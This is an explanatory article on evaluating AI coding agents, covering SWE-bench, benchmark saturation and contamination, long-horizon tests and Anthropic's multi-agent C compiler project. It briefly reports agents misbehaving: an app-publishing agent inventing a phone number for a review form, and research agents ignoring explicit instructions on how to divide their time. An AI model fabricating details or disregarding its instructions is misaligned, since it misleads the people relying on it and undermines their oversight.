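# Long-running coding projects as tests of what AI models can do

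## Coding agents and how they are usually tested

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run commands and act on the results over many steps. Programmers use them to fix bugs, add features and write whole programs. Researchers usually test agents with a benchmark, a fixed set of short tasks that are marked automatically and scored as a percentage. Some researchers have begun to give agents one very large project instead, such as writing a compiler that can build the Linux operating system, and to study where they fail. Most of the terms and much of the method in these studies come from ordinary benchmarks.

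### A small task, step by step

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a harness, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and feedback and keeps it running. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are both harnesses.

Anthropic illustrates the cycle with a request to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The harness sends the model the request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call to run the project's tests. The harness runs them and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model then sends calls to read auth.ts and its test file, and the harness returns the contents of both. The model's next calls edit auth.ts and rerun the tests, and this time all three pass. Finally, the model reports the fix in one sentence. Because that reply contains no tool call,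 the harness stops. A bigger job, such as reorganising the login code and updating its tests, follows the same cycle through dozens of tool calls.

The cycle ends when the model stops calling tools, whether or not the work is correct, so measuring an agent requires a separate check on the result. A benchmark score depends heavily on the harness as well as the model. GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of bug-fixing tasks with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

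### Tokens and the context window

Models read and write text in tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words, and companies measure and price a model's use by the token. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. Its product page for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models of late 2026, lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written.

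The context window is the amount of text a model can consider at once, including what it writes. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and gives a limit of one million tokens for models such as Claude Fable 5. An agent fills this space quickly because the harness sends the model the whole conversation so far at every step, including each file and each command's output, as *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains for OpenAI's harness.

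Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens. After 100 steps the conversation is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 200,000 tokens, or about ten million. This total grows with the square of the number of steps. Companies reduce the cost by caching, which means storing the computation for the unchanged beginning of the conversation. Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million tokens for cached text, so those ten million tokens cost under $4 instead of about $80.

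Caching does not enlarge the context window. At 2,000 tokens a step, a million-token window is full after 500 steps, and a project lasting days takes many more. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of very long tasks, reports one run that used 877 million tokens. Across all runs, the models wrote only about 0.5% of the tokens, and most of the rest was earlier conversation that the harness sent again.

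Models' accuracy and recall decline as the text in the context window gets longer, even before the window is full. An engineer at Anthropic found that models lost track of what they were doing on long tasks, and that some began to wrap up early as they neared what they took to be the limit. Harness designers have two main remedies. The first is compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. The agent carries on without a break, but the summary can omit detailed instructions from early in the project. The second is to start a fresh agent with an empty window and a file of notes on what the previous agent did and what remains. How well this works depends on the notes. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed fresh starts on long projects. Claude Opus 4.5 showed little tendency to wrap up early, so the engineer dropped the fresh starts and relied on compaction.

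### How SWE-bench works

The standard example of a coding benchmark is SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released in 2023. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on an issue, a user's written report of a bug or missing feature, that the project's programmers later resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from just before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue.

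In one issue, a user of SymPy, an algebra library, reported that the function kernS crashed when given the expression (2\*x)/(x-1). When the project's programmers fixed the bug, they added a test that checks that kernS returns 2x/(x-1) for this expression.

That test is part of the task's verifier, the tests or checks used to decide whether the agent's work counts as a success. A SWE-bench verifier has two groups of tests. Tests in the first group, such as the kernS test, failed before the human fix and should pass after it. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the human fix, and are included to check that the agent hasn't broken something else. The agent has to pass every test in both groups.

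These tests are hidden, meaning the agent never sees them while it works. If an agent could see the kernS test, it could add a line that returns the expected answer for that one expression without fixing the fault.

The score is the percentage of tasks solved. Researchers often report it as pass@1, the share of single attempts that pass the verifier. If an agent tries two tasks four times each, and passes the first every time and the second once, its pass@1 is five out of eight, or 62.5%. Under pass@4, which counts a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, the same agent scores 100%. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, recommend watching the single-attempt figure. Some harnesses generate several solutions and pick the best, which raises the score and the cost, but a programmer using an agent normally gets one attempt.

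Many of the original tasks were unfair. Some issues were too vague, and some tests checked for things that weren't in the issue. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each task, and discarded 68.3% of them. It built SWE-bench Verified from 500 of the rest. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. The new set leans towards easier tasks, but OpenAI also found improvement among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if many of the discarded tasks had been impossible.

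### Why such tests wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that its scores no longer distinguish them. SWE-bench Verified became saturated in about a year and a half. By February 2026 the top score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months before. According to the Latent Space podcast episode *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, one new Claude model scored 0.1 points below its predecessor.

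That month OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, and the first is faulty tests. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs and had at least six engineers examine each. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, the tests import a function named get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

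OpenAI picked these 138 tasks because a model struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. That is still about 82 bad tasks out of 500, or one in six. An excellent engineer with no prior knowledge of the answers might score no higher than about 84%, so the best models of early 2026 could legitimately raise their scores by almost nothing. In mid-2025, Brand and Denain had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were bad, after checking 40 of those that leading agents failed.

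The second reason is contamination, which means that a model's training data included a test's solution or the code the test is based on. SWE-bench tasks come from popular public projects, and AI companies train on public code. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. The questioning model had the answers and up to 15 turns to draw them out, so the exercise is good evidence that some of the tasks were in the models' training data, but weak evidence of how much this raised their scores. GPT-5.2 provided a more direct sign of contamination when it solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning a parameter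 that the hidden tests required but the issue did not ask for, and it was roughly right about which later version of the software included that parameter.

Faulty tests lower a score and contamination raises it, and a reader cannot separate the two effects from the percentage alone. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page.

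OpenAI at first recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, with longer tasks. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Much of the trouble is that the tasks rely on tests that programmers wrote to confirm a particular change they had just made, often after a long discussion that the agent never sees. Such tests are a poor general standard for judging whether an agent has solved the problem.

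Newer benchmarks try to avoid this. Epoch AI reports results for DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks that the company Datacurve wrote from scratch and never submitted to the public projects they concern. Its verifiers accept any implementation that behaves correctly. Better tests and fresh tasks help with two of the reasons benchmarks become less useful. But models can still improve until they solve nearly every task, so the tasks also have to get harder.

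### From one function to a whole program

One way to make a task harder is to make it bigger. The smallest common coding tests consist of writing a single function, such as one that sorts a list of dates, with no existing code to read. In a SWE-bench-style bug fix, the agent has to find its way around a large codebase, but the final change is usually small. Reviewers estimated that 39% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes, and another 52% between 15 minutes and an hour. The original fixes changed an average of 5 lines of code in the first group and 14 in the second. The time estimates may be too low. When the evaluation organisation METR had engineers do four of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, though four tasks are too few to be sure.

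The largest tasks involve building whole programs. SWE-Marathon has 20 tasks, including a spreadsheet application and a C compiler, and each would take a human expert between 40 and 400 hours by the benchmark's own estimates. The "time horizon" also uses human time, measuring progress by the length of task a model can complete.

| Size of task | Human time | Model spending per attempt |
|---|---|---|
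| One function | Minutes | About 5 cents |
| One bug fix | Usually under an hour | About $1 |
| A whole program | 40 to 400 hours | About $10 to $220 on average, more for the longest runs |

The spending figures are rough estimates at Fable 5.2's prices. The estimate for the function assumes 1,000 tokens read and 1,000 written. The one for the bug fix assumes 25 steps of 2,000 tokens, with caching and a quarter of the tokens written by the model. The one for the whole program uses SWE-Marathon's average of 27.2 million tokens per run, and its range runs from the cost with full use of the cache to the cost with none. Desai and colleagues report that single runs can cost hundreds of dollars and a full round of testing tens of thousands, which is one reason researchers run large tasks rarely and in small numbers.

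Compilers come up most often in this kind of testing, partly because of the C compiler that sixteen agents wrote at Anthropic. A compiler translates code written in a language such as C into instructions that a processor carries out. It has to handle every legal combination of the language's features, and a mistake can make a correct program crash or give wrong answers. Linux consists of millions of lines of C, so building it is a hard test for a new compiler.

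Nobody could write out by hand the correct behaviour of every program a compiler might have to translate. Testers therefore often compare the agent's program with a reference program, an existing one they trust. SWE-Marathon's compiler task runs 896 such comparisons against GCC, a long-established free C compiler. For example, a tester might take a short C program that adds the numbers from 1 to 10 and prints the total, compile it with both GCC and the agent's compiler, and run the two results. If GCC's version prints 55 and the other prints 45, the agent's compiler has a bug, perhaps in how it translates the end of a loop.

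## Why test a model on a project it can barely finish

The clearest statement of the purpose comes from Nicholas Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted to find what models "can just barely achieve today" so as to prepare for what later models will do reliably. The argument has three premises:

- Easy tests no longer tell the best models apart.
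- Failures near the limit of a model's ability show what it lacks.
- Rare success now comes before dependable success later.

Each premise needs its own support. For example, a hard project could be a good way to find a model's weaknesses but a poor way to predict what the next model will do.

### Why very easy and very hard tests both lose information

Like SWE-bench Verified, METR's test of models' time horizons at a 50% success rate had become less useful. By February 2026, METR was running short of tasks that the best models failed. Claude Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of its 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, according to *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a post by METR's Ajeya Cotra on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

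A simple statistical model shows why this happens. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on one scale and assume that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the score responds to the gap between them. They fitted this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models. Under it, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal e^(a(C − D)), so a given gain in capability multiplies the odds by the same number wherever the model starts. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) applies the same kind of curve to single tasks, which means the reasoning also covers a single large project.

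Suppose a better model multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1, which rise to 2.7, so its score rises to 73%. The same multiplier raises a score of 98% to only 99.3%, and a score of 5% to about 12.5%.

| Score of the older model | Score of the better model | Attempts per model needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 99.3% | About 1,350 |
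| 50% | 73% | About 70 |
| 5% | 12.5% | About 220 |

The last column assumes independent attempts, the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The easy test is the worst of the three, but a project that models rarely finish is also a poor way to compare them. Carlini's compiler cost just under $20,000 in model use, so 220 attempts would cost more than $4 million per model. With three attempts each, there is a 57% chance that neither model succeeds, in which case the tester learns nothing about which is better. Repeated failures also reveal little about how close a model is to succeeding. Ho and colleagues give the extreme example of the original GPT and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. They also suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of benchmarks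 on which nearly every model scores close to zero.

The curve is a simplification, because a model's abilities can't be fully described by a single number. For instance, Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than Ho and colleagues' fit predicted, and worse on a benchmark that uses images.

### A ladder of milestones

Testers can recover much of the lost information by dividing the project into milestones of increasing difficulty. A C compiler might first have to compile a suite of small test programs, then real programs such as the database SQLite, and finally Linux. In the illustration below, each improvement multiplies the odds of success at every milestone by e.

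| Milestone | Current model | After one improvement | After three improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tests | 95% | 98% | 99.7% |
| Real programs | 50% | 73% | 95% |
| Linux | 5% | 12.5% | 51% |

The real programs are the most informative milestone at first, and Linux becomes the most informative as the models improve. Scores on at least one milestone are always near the middle of the range, where they change most.

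Carlini tested successive Claude models on the compiler project. The earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that built Linux. If Carlini had recorded only whether each compiler built Linux, Opus 4.5 would have looked no better than its predecessors.

The tests within a single run are not independent trials, because one bug in how the compiler handles loops can fail hundreds of small tests at once. The share of tests passed also doesn't show how much work remains. The compiler Opus 4.6 wrote passed 99% of the tests in most suites but still needed GCC for one part of the Linux build.

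### What testers learn from failures

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general case for testing agents on a few long, realistic tasks. It proposes that researchers allow human help with obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested, and that they judge the result mainly by reading logs of the agent's actions. It counts the C compiler as an example, although the agents that wrote it worked in a closed environment.

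Some researchers argue that benchmark scores can be too high or too low. If a task is precise enough to mark automatically, developers can also train models on tasks like it, so scores may overstate what a model can do elsewhere. Scores may also be too low because an agent can fail on something incidental, such as a website's check that the visitor is human. Measuring average performance takes many tasks, but a few well-funded attempts can show the best a model can do, which gives institutions some warning before an ability becomes cheap and common.

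In the group's first experiment, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent wrote and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, for $25. It then spent about $975 over ten days checking whether Apple had approved the app, which Apple eventually did. People stepped in five times, but only once because the agent had made a mistake, losing track of some login details. According to the logs, it had also invented a phone number for Apple's review form. Neither fault would have shown up in a pass/fail score. The researchers told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing, since spammers could use agents to submit apps in bulk.

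Outright failures can be informative too, because a record of what went wrong is far more useful to someone trying to improve agents than a score of zero. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The papers' authors rejected both attempts. Kirgis and colleagues then spent over a hundred hours reading the logs. They found that the agents had dropped promising ideas based on poor or synthetic data, ignored explicit instructions about how to divide their time, and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

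This is still an interpretation. Some team members thought the agents lacked creativity, while others thought the agents had become stuck on an early view and could not use criticism. Reading logs is a good way to find possible explanations, but researchers have to change one thing at a time and rerun the agent to choose between them.

### From rare success to dependable success

If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this formula to predict rare behaviour from small samples. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. It would need a 96.6% success rate to have a 50% chance of succeeding in all 20.

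Real agents show gaps of this kind. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), agents tried each of 507 business tasks 20 times. Kimi K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% every time. Claude Opus 5 had the highest share of tasks solved every time, at 48%.

If ability improves smoothly, a model will succeed rarely before it succeeds reliably. On the curve used above, raising the success rate from 5% to 95% multiplies the odds of success by 361, which takes about six improvements of the size in the table. Later models may make those improvements slowly or not at all. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that the success rate over many attempts "neither predicts nor bounds" what a model can do after further training.

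The premise is still plausible as a forecast, because developers can train a model by rewarding its successful attempts. This makes the successful behaviour more common, and it works best when there are some successes to reward. Only the record of successive models can show how often the premise holds and how long the change takes.

### What a long task adds to many short ones

If a 200-hour project is just 200 one-hour tasks in a row, a benchmark of one-hour tasks would measure the same ability at much lower cost.

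In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure whether a long task is harder than its separate parts would predict. Suppose an agent succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time when it does them separately. If nothing else changes, it should complete all four in a single run 0.8^4 = 41% of the time, because it has more chances to fail. If it succeeds only 10% of the time, something about the longer run made the work harder. Peng and colleagues call the natural logarithm of predicted over actual success the "horizon residual". Here it is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.4, and it would be zero if the agent succeeded at the predicted rate.

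To measure this on a real project, testers divide the work into stages, each with its own check. They start the agent on each stage with a correct copy of the earlier work, multiply the stages' success rates, and compare the product with the success rate of full runs. The model, harness and tools have to stay the same throughout.

Peng and colleagues ran no experiment of their own, but they cite two benchmarks that suggest agents do worse when they have to build on their own earlier work. In ChainSWE, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each fix from correct code, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. In SWE-Milestone, agents scored about 80% or more on separate stages of a software project, while the best score for continuous work on one codebase was 38%. The SWE-Milestone comparison is weaker evidence, because nobody has multiplied the stage scores together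 to predict the continuous result.

The residual is hard to measure on the projects that interest Carlini. In the four-repair example, 20 trials of each stage and 20 full runs would give a standard error of about 0.7, so a residual of 1.4 would be barely distinguishable from zero. When predicted and actual success are both close to zero, comparing them provides almost no information.

A clear residual would not identify the cause either. Peng and colleagues point out that in SWE-Marathon, none of the 71 runs that used compaction passed, while 8.9% of the others did. Compaction may have caused the failures, or the runs that needed it may already have been failing.

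In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) varied task length directly. They define length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need to finish the task, so an agent's mistakes don't add to it. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together, and collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

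Success generally held fairly steady at first and then dropped sharply, very early for websites and later for operating systems and databases. If the chance of success were the same at every stage, each drop would be smaller than the last. At 90% per stage, for example, overall success would go from 90% to 81%, 73% and 66%. The sudden fall suggests that the later stages were harder or that earlier work got in the way, but Wang and colleagues did not test the stages separately, so we can't tell which from their results.

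After the drop, the gap between models narrowed in three of the four areas, as expected when scores approach zero. Wang and colleagues also used a language model to label the causes of failure, and found that planning errors and forgotten instructions were prominent. The model's labels agreed closely with a human's on a sample of 40 runs. The researchers conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems. Their evidence is thin, since their success curves cover only GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now old, and none of the tasks was a large software project.

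Cotra suspects that beyond a certain point, a project's length stops measuring its difficulty. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide among several people, because each action depends on the one before. A day's work on a small game is also hard to divide, but a month-long project is fairly easy, and people almost always split up projects that would take one person years. Cotra suggests that most of these large projects may be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks, much as a hundred-question arithmetic test is a hundred very short tasks.

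If that were entirely true, agents that could dependably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size. Some would manage the work and others would carry it out, using written records in place of a shared memory. Cotra doubts that this will fully work. People on a team benefit from an understanding of the whole project that their task lists don't capture, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. The ChainSWE result is also evidence against the strongest version of the idea, since those agents did worse when they had to build on their own earlier work.

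The compiler project partly fits Cotra's account. Agents could easily split hundreds of small tests among themselves, but when they tried to compile Linux, they kept running into the same bug until Carlini found a way to divide the job.

One response is to measure difficulty by how long a large team would need, as a colleague of Cotra's has proposed. But a figure such as "400 hours" does not show whether a project has many independent stages or a long chain of dependent ones. Peng and colleagues would instead count the stages in a project and, separately, the longest chain of stages that depend on one another. A hundred independent renamings take a lot of work, but almost none of them depend on each other. Changing a database's structure and then updating the storage code, programming interface and application that rely on it involves fewer stages but a much longer chain.

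### Objections in principle

A few trials cannot establish an agent's success rate precisely. At 95% confidence, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, and three failures in three attempts are compatible with a rate as high as 63%. Kapoor and colleagues accept that a handful of runs cannot rank agents, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than two agents do. But they argue that a single success is enough to show that something is possible, and they recommend reporting success rates over repeated attempts where feasible.

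This reply is good when the agent succeeds but weak when it fails. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal essay by a METR researcher, explains that AI companies justify releasing models partly by showing that the models cannot do certain dangerous things. A few failed attempts at a large project can't establish that a model is unable to do something.

Testers choose the project, so they can pick one that suits agents, or try several and publicise the one that worked. A C compiler suits agents well because it has a precise specification, large test suites and a trusted reference program. In February 2026 Cotra thought that agents' time horizon on extremely well-specified projects was already above 100 hours, compared with about 12 hours on METR's ordinary tasks.

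Testers can reduce the problem by stating in advance what counts as success, publishing their logs and using the same project for later models, as Carlini did. Kirgis and colleagues, some of whom are known to be sceptical of explosive AI progress, want to recruit researchers who disagree with them. These steps make it harder to mislead readers, but they do not show that success on a compiler carries over to less tidy work.

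**Results depend on the harness.** Carlini put most of the effort into the tests, feedback and working environment, so the compiler partly measures Carlini's skill. Even simple settings can have surprising effects. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, in which a higher reasoning-effort setting lowered accuracy more often than not.

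To find out what is possible, testers should use the best harness they can build and credit the result to the model and harness together. To compare models, they should keep the harness fixed. Doing both is difficult because a harness that makes up for one model's weaknesses may hold back the next model.

**There is no human baseline.** Carlini believes the compiler cost a fraction of what writing it by hand would have, but no engineer did the same job under the same conditions. Such comparisons are expensive. The METR researcher's essay estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. At that rate, two human attempts at a 400-hour project would cost about $250,000.

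Testers can compare how far different models get on a project, or check a compiler's output against GCC's, without knowing how long a person would take to do the same work. They need that figure to say how much human work an agent can replace, but for very large projects it is usually an estimate.

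## The C compiler built by sixteen Claude agents

In February 2026 Carlini published an account of the compiler project, along with the compiler's source code and change history, so that other engineers could test the result. The agents had to write an optimising C compiler from scratch in the Rust programming language, using only Rust's standard library and without internet access. The compiler had to be compatible with GCC, produce code for several kinds of processor, and build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

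Carlini decided a few points of the design in advance. For example, he required the compiler to translate C into "static single assignment" form, in which each variable is assigned a value only once, because many standard optimisations work on code in that form. The agents had to work out how.

### How the agents ran

An ordinary coding agent works until it needs a person to answer a question or give it more to do. Carlini ran Claude Code in a loop, using a short script. Each time a session ends, the script starts a new one with the same instructions, which tell the agent to break the problem into small pieces, track its work, decide what to do next and continue until the compiler is perfect. One agent accidentally ended its loop by running a command that killed the script.

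Sixteen agents worked in parallel, each in its own container, a sealed-off environment with a separate copy of the code. The copies came from one shared repository managed by Git, the standard tool for tracking changes and merging the work of several programmers. There was no manager agent, and the agents could not send each other messages. They coordinated through files in the repository:

1. An agent claims a job by adding a small text file to a shared folder. A file named parse_if_statement.txt, for instance, claims the code that reads C's "if" statements.
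2. If two agents claim the same job, Git rejects the second claim, and that agent has to choose something else.
3. The agent does the work, merges in whatever the others have changed in the meantime, sends the result to the shared repository and deletes its claim.
4. The session ends, and the script starts a new one in a fresh container.

The agents' changes often conflicted, and the agents resolved the conflicts themselves. They usually worked on the next obvious problem. When they got stuck on a bug, they often kept a list of the fixes that had failed.

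Such notes were important because every session began with an empty context window. The agents ran roughly 2,000 sessions in two weeks, or about 125 each, so an agent that ran around the clock would have started a new session about every three hours. Carlini told the agents to keep detailed guides and progress files up to date. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), a review by an experienced compiler writer, found a guide in each of the 32 source directories, averaging 560 lines.

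Some agents had special roles. Language models often rewrite functions that already exist, so one agent looked for duplicate code and merged it. Another worked on the speed of the compiler, and a third on the speed of the programs it produced. A fourth criticised the design as a Rust programmer would and reorganised the code, and a fifth maintained the documentation.

### Tests designed for a model

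An agent works towards whatever its verifier rewards, so it will solve the wrong problem if the verifier has gaps. Carlini collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build well-known open-source programs, watched for the agents' mistakes and added tests to catch them. Near the end of the project, new features began to break old ones. Carlini then added a continuous integration system, which tests each change automatically, and stricter rules to stop agents from submitting changes that broke existing code.

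The test output also had to suit the agents' limited context windows. Each run prints a few lines at most and saves the details in a log file. The log puts each failure on one line with the word ERROR and the reason, so an agent can find it with a text search. The harness calculates totals in advance so that the agents don't use tokens counting.

Another problem was that the model has no sense of time and will run tests for hours. Carlini added a fast option that runs a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always gets the same sample, so a new failure must come from a change in the code. Different agents get different samples, so with sixteen agents and 10% samples, the chance that at least one agent is running any given test is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. With 1% samples, it is about 15%.

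### Finding kernel bugs with GCC

The small tests were easy to divide among the agents. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent moved on to a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis, which are both databases.

Compiling Linux gave the agents no separate tasks to divide among themselves, because the only test was whether the whole kernel worked. If the compiler mistranslates forty files, the kernel may crash on the first of them every time, which hides the errors in the other thirty-nine. All sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

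Carlini's solution was to use GCC as a reference compiler. A compiler translates each C file separately, and a program called a linker joins the results, so two compilers can each build part of the same kernel. The new harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the harness could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again.

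The search is quick because each build can rule out half of the remaining files. Suppose a kernel has 2,000 files and Claude's compiler mistranslates exactly one. The first build compiles 1,000 files with Claude's compiler and the other 1,000 with GCC. If the kernel fails, the bad file is in the first group, and if it works, the bad file is in the second. Further builds narrow those 1,000 files to 500, 250, 125, at most 63, and so on down to 1, which makes 11 builds in all. Checking the files one at a time could take almost 2,000 builds. The number of builds grows only with the logarithm of the number of files, so the 2,844 C files in a standard x86 build of Linux 6.9 would need 12.

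The random selection let the agents work in parallel again. If 40 of the 2,000 files are bad and each agent tests 100 files chosen at random, an agent will have two bad files on average. Each of those two files has only a 5% chance of being in a given other agent's selection, so most agents are looking for different bugs.

Some failures appeared only when Claude's compiler had compiled both files in a particular pair. For example, file A might leave stray data in the unused half of a register, one of the processor's few fast storage slots, and file B might wrongly read the whole register. GCC's version of B would ignore the stray data, and GCC's version of A might not leave any. In that case, each file would work as long as GCC compiled the other.

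Simple halving can't find such a pair reliably. About half the time, A and B fall into different halves, and both test builds work even though the full build fails. Carlini therefore used delta debugging, which handles this by trying smaller groups. For example, the 2,000 files might be split into four groups of 500, with A in the first and B in the third. Switching the second group back to GCC doesn't fix the build, so the search can drop those files, and it can drop the fourth group for the same reason. The search then repeats on the remaining 1,000 files with smaller groups until only A and B are left.

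GCC helped the agents narrow down where a bug was, but they still had to work out what was wrong with the translation and correct it.

### Results, and what earlier models managed

The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, or about 1,400 for each of the roughly 100,000 lines in the finished compiler. A line of code seldom takes more than a few dozen tokens, so nearly everything they wrote was reasoning, commands, notes and code that they later replaced. The compiler cost just under $20,000, or about 20 cents a line, not counting Carlini's time.

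According to Carlini, the compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It can also compile SQLite, Redis, the database Postgres, the video software FFmpeg, the machine emulator QEMU and the game Doom. The suites on which it passed 99% of the tests include GCC's "torture" tests, many small programs meant to expose compiler bugs. The agents chose their work by looking at which tests failed, whereas SWE-bench's tests are hidden from the model. The 99% is therefore weak evidence of how well the compiler handles programs that nobody had tried on it.

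Opus 4.5 had come closest of the earlier Claude 4 models that Carlini tried on the project. Its compiler failed only on large real programs. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and less than three months later Claude had written a compiler that could build Linux.

It is hard to say how much of that step came from the new model, because Carlini doesn't give budgets, scores or numbers of attempts for the earlier models, or say whether they had the same tests. The GCC comparison can't explain the whole difference, though. Carlini introduced it for Linux, after the compiler had passed 99% of the small tests and the agents had moved on to real programs. Opus 4.5 had failed on large programs, and Opus 4.6 reached that stage without the comparison.

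Carlini's comparison ends with Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has since released much stronger models. SWE-Marathon's compiler task is a more standardised way to compare newer models on similar work.

### What the compiler could not do

Programmers often use "compiler" for a whole chain of tools. A preprocessor expands the source code, the compiler proper translates it into assembly language, an assembler turns that into machine code, and a linker joins the pieces into a program. The agents were most successful with the preprocessor and the compiler proper.

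One gap was in the code that starts Linux on an x86 computer. These processors start up in a 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for the code that runs in it. Opus 4.6 could get the compiler to produce correct 16-bit code only by a roundabout method, and the resulting code was over 60 kilobytes. The compiler therefore calls GCC for this part. ARM and RISC-V processors don't need 16-bit startup code.

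The agents started the assembler and linker last, and both were still buggy when Carlini published. Carlini's demonstration video used GCC's versions. Three days later, *CCC vs GCC* (2026), a comparison of Claude's C Compiler (CCC) with GCC, reported that the repository now contained its own assembler and linker. The tester tried to build Linux 6.9 for x86, using GCC for the 16-bit code and for files already in assembly language. Claude's compiler compiled all 2,844 C files without an error, but the linker then reported 40,784 errors and the build did not produce a kernel.

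The faults were in the tables a linker uses to connect one file to another. An assembler writes those tables, so the new assembler is a likely cause, and the result doesn't contradict Carlini's demonstration. But it means the x86 kernel in February depended on GCC for more than the 16-bit code.

Carlini also acknowledged that the compiled programs ran slower than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Other people's measurements vary enormously. In *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, Gnanasekaran used a program that simulates a Turing machine (a simple theoretical computer) and found Claude's compiler slightly ahead of GCC without optimisation. *CCC vs GCC* used a loop with 32 variables and a set of 42 SQLite operations.

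| Program | Compared with GCC, no optimisation | Compared with GCC, optimised |
|---|---|---|
| Turing machine simulator | 12% faster | 2.76 times slower |
| Loop with 32 variables | 4.2 times slower | 41.6 times slower |
| SQLite, 42 operations | 737 times slower | 1,242 times slower |

The main cause in ordinary code is poor use of registers. Code from Claude's compiler writes a value to memory after nearly every operation and reads it back for the next. Optimised GCC code adds two numbers and returns the answer in two instructions, while code from Claude's compiler first copies both numbers to memory and loads them again. Asking for more optimisation doesn't help, because the compiler ignores the setting and produces an identical file.

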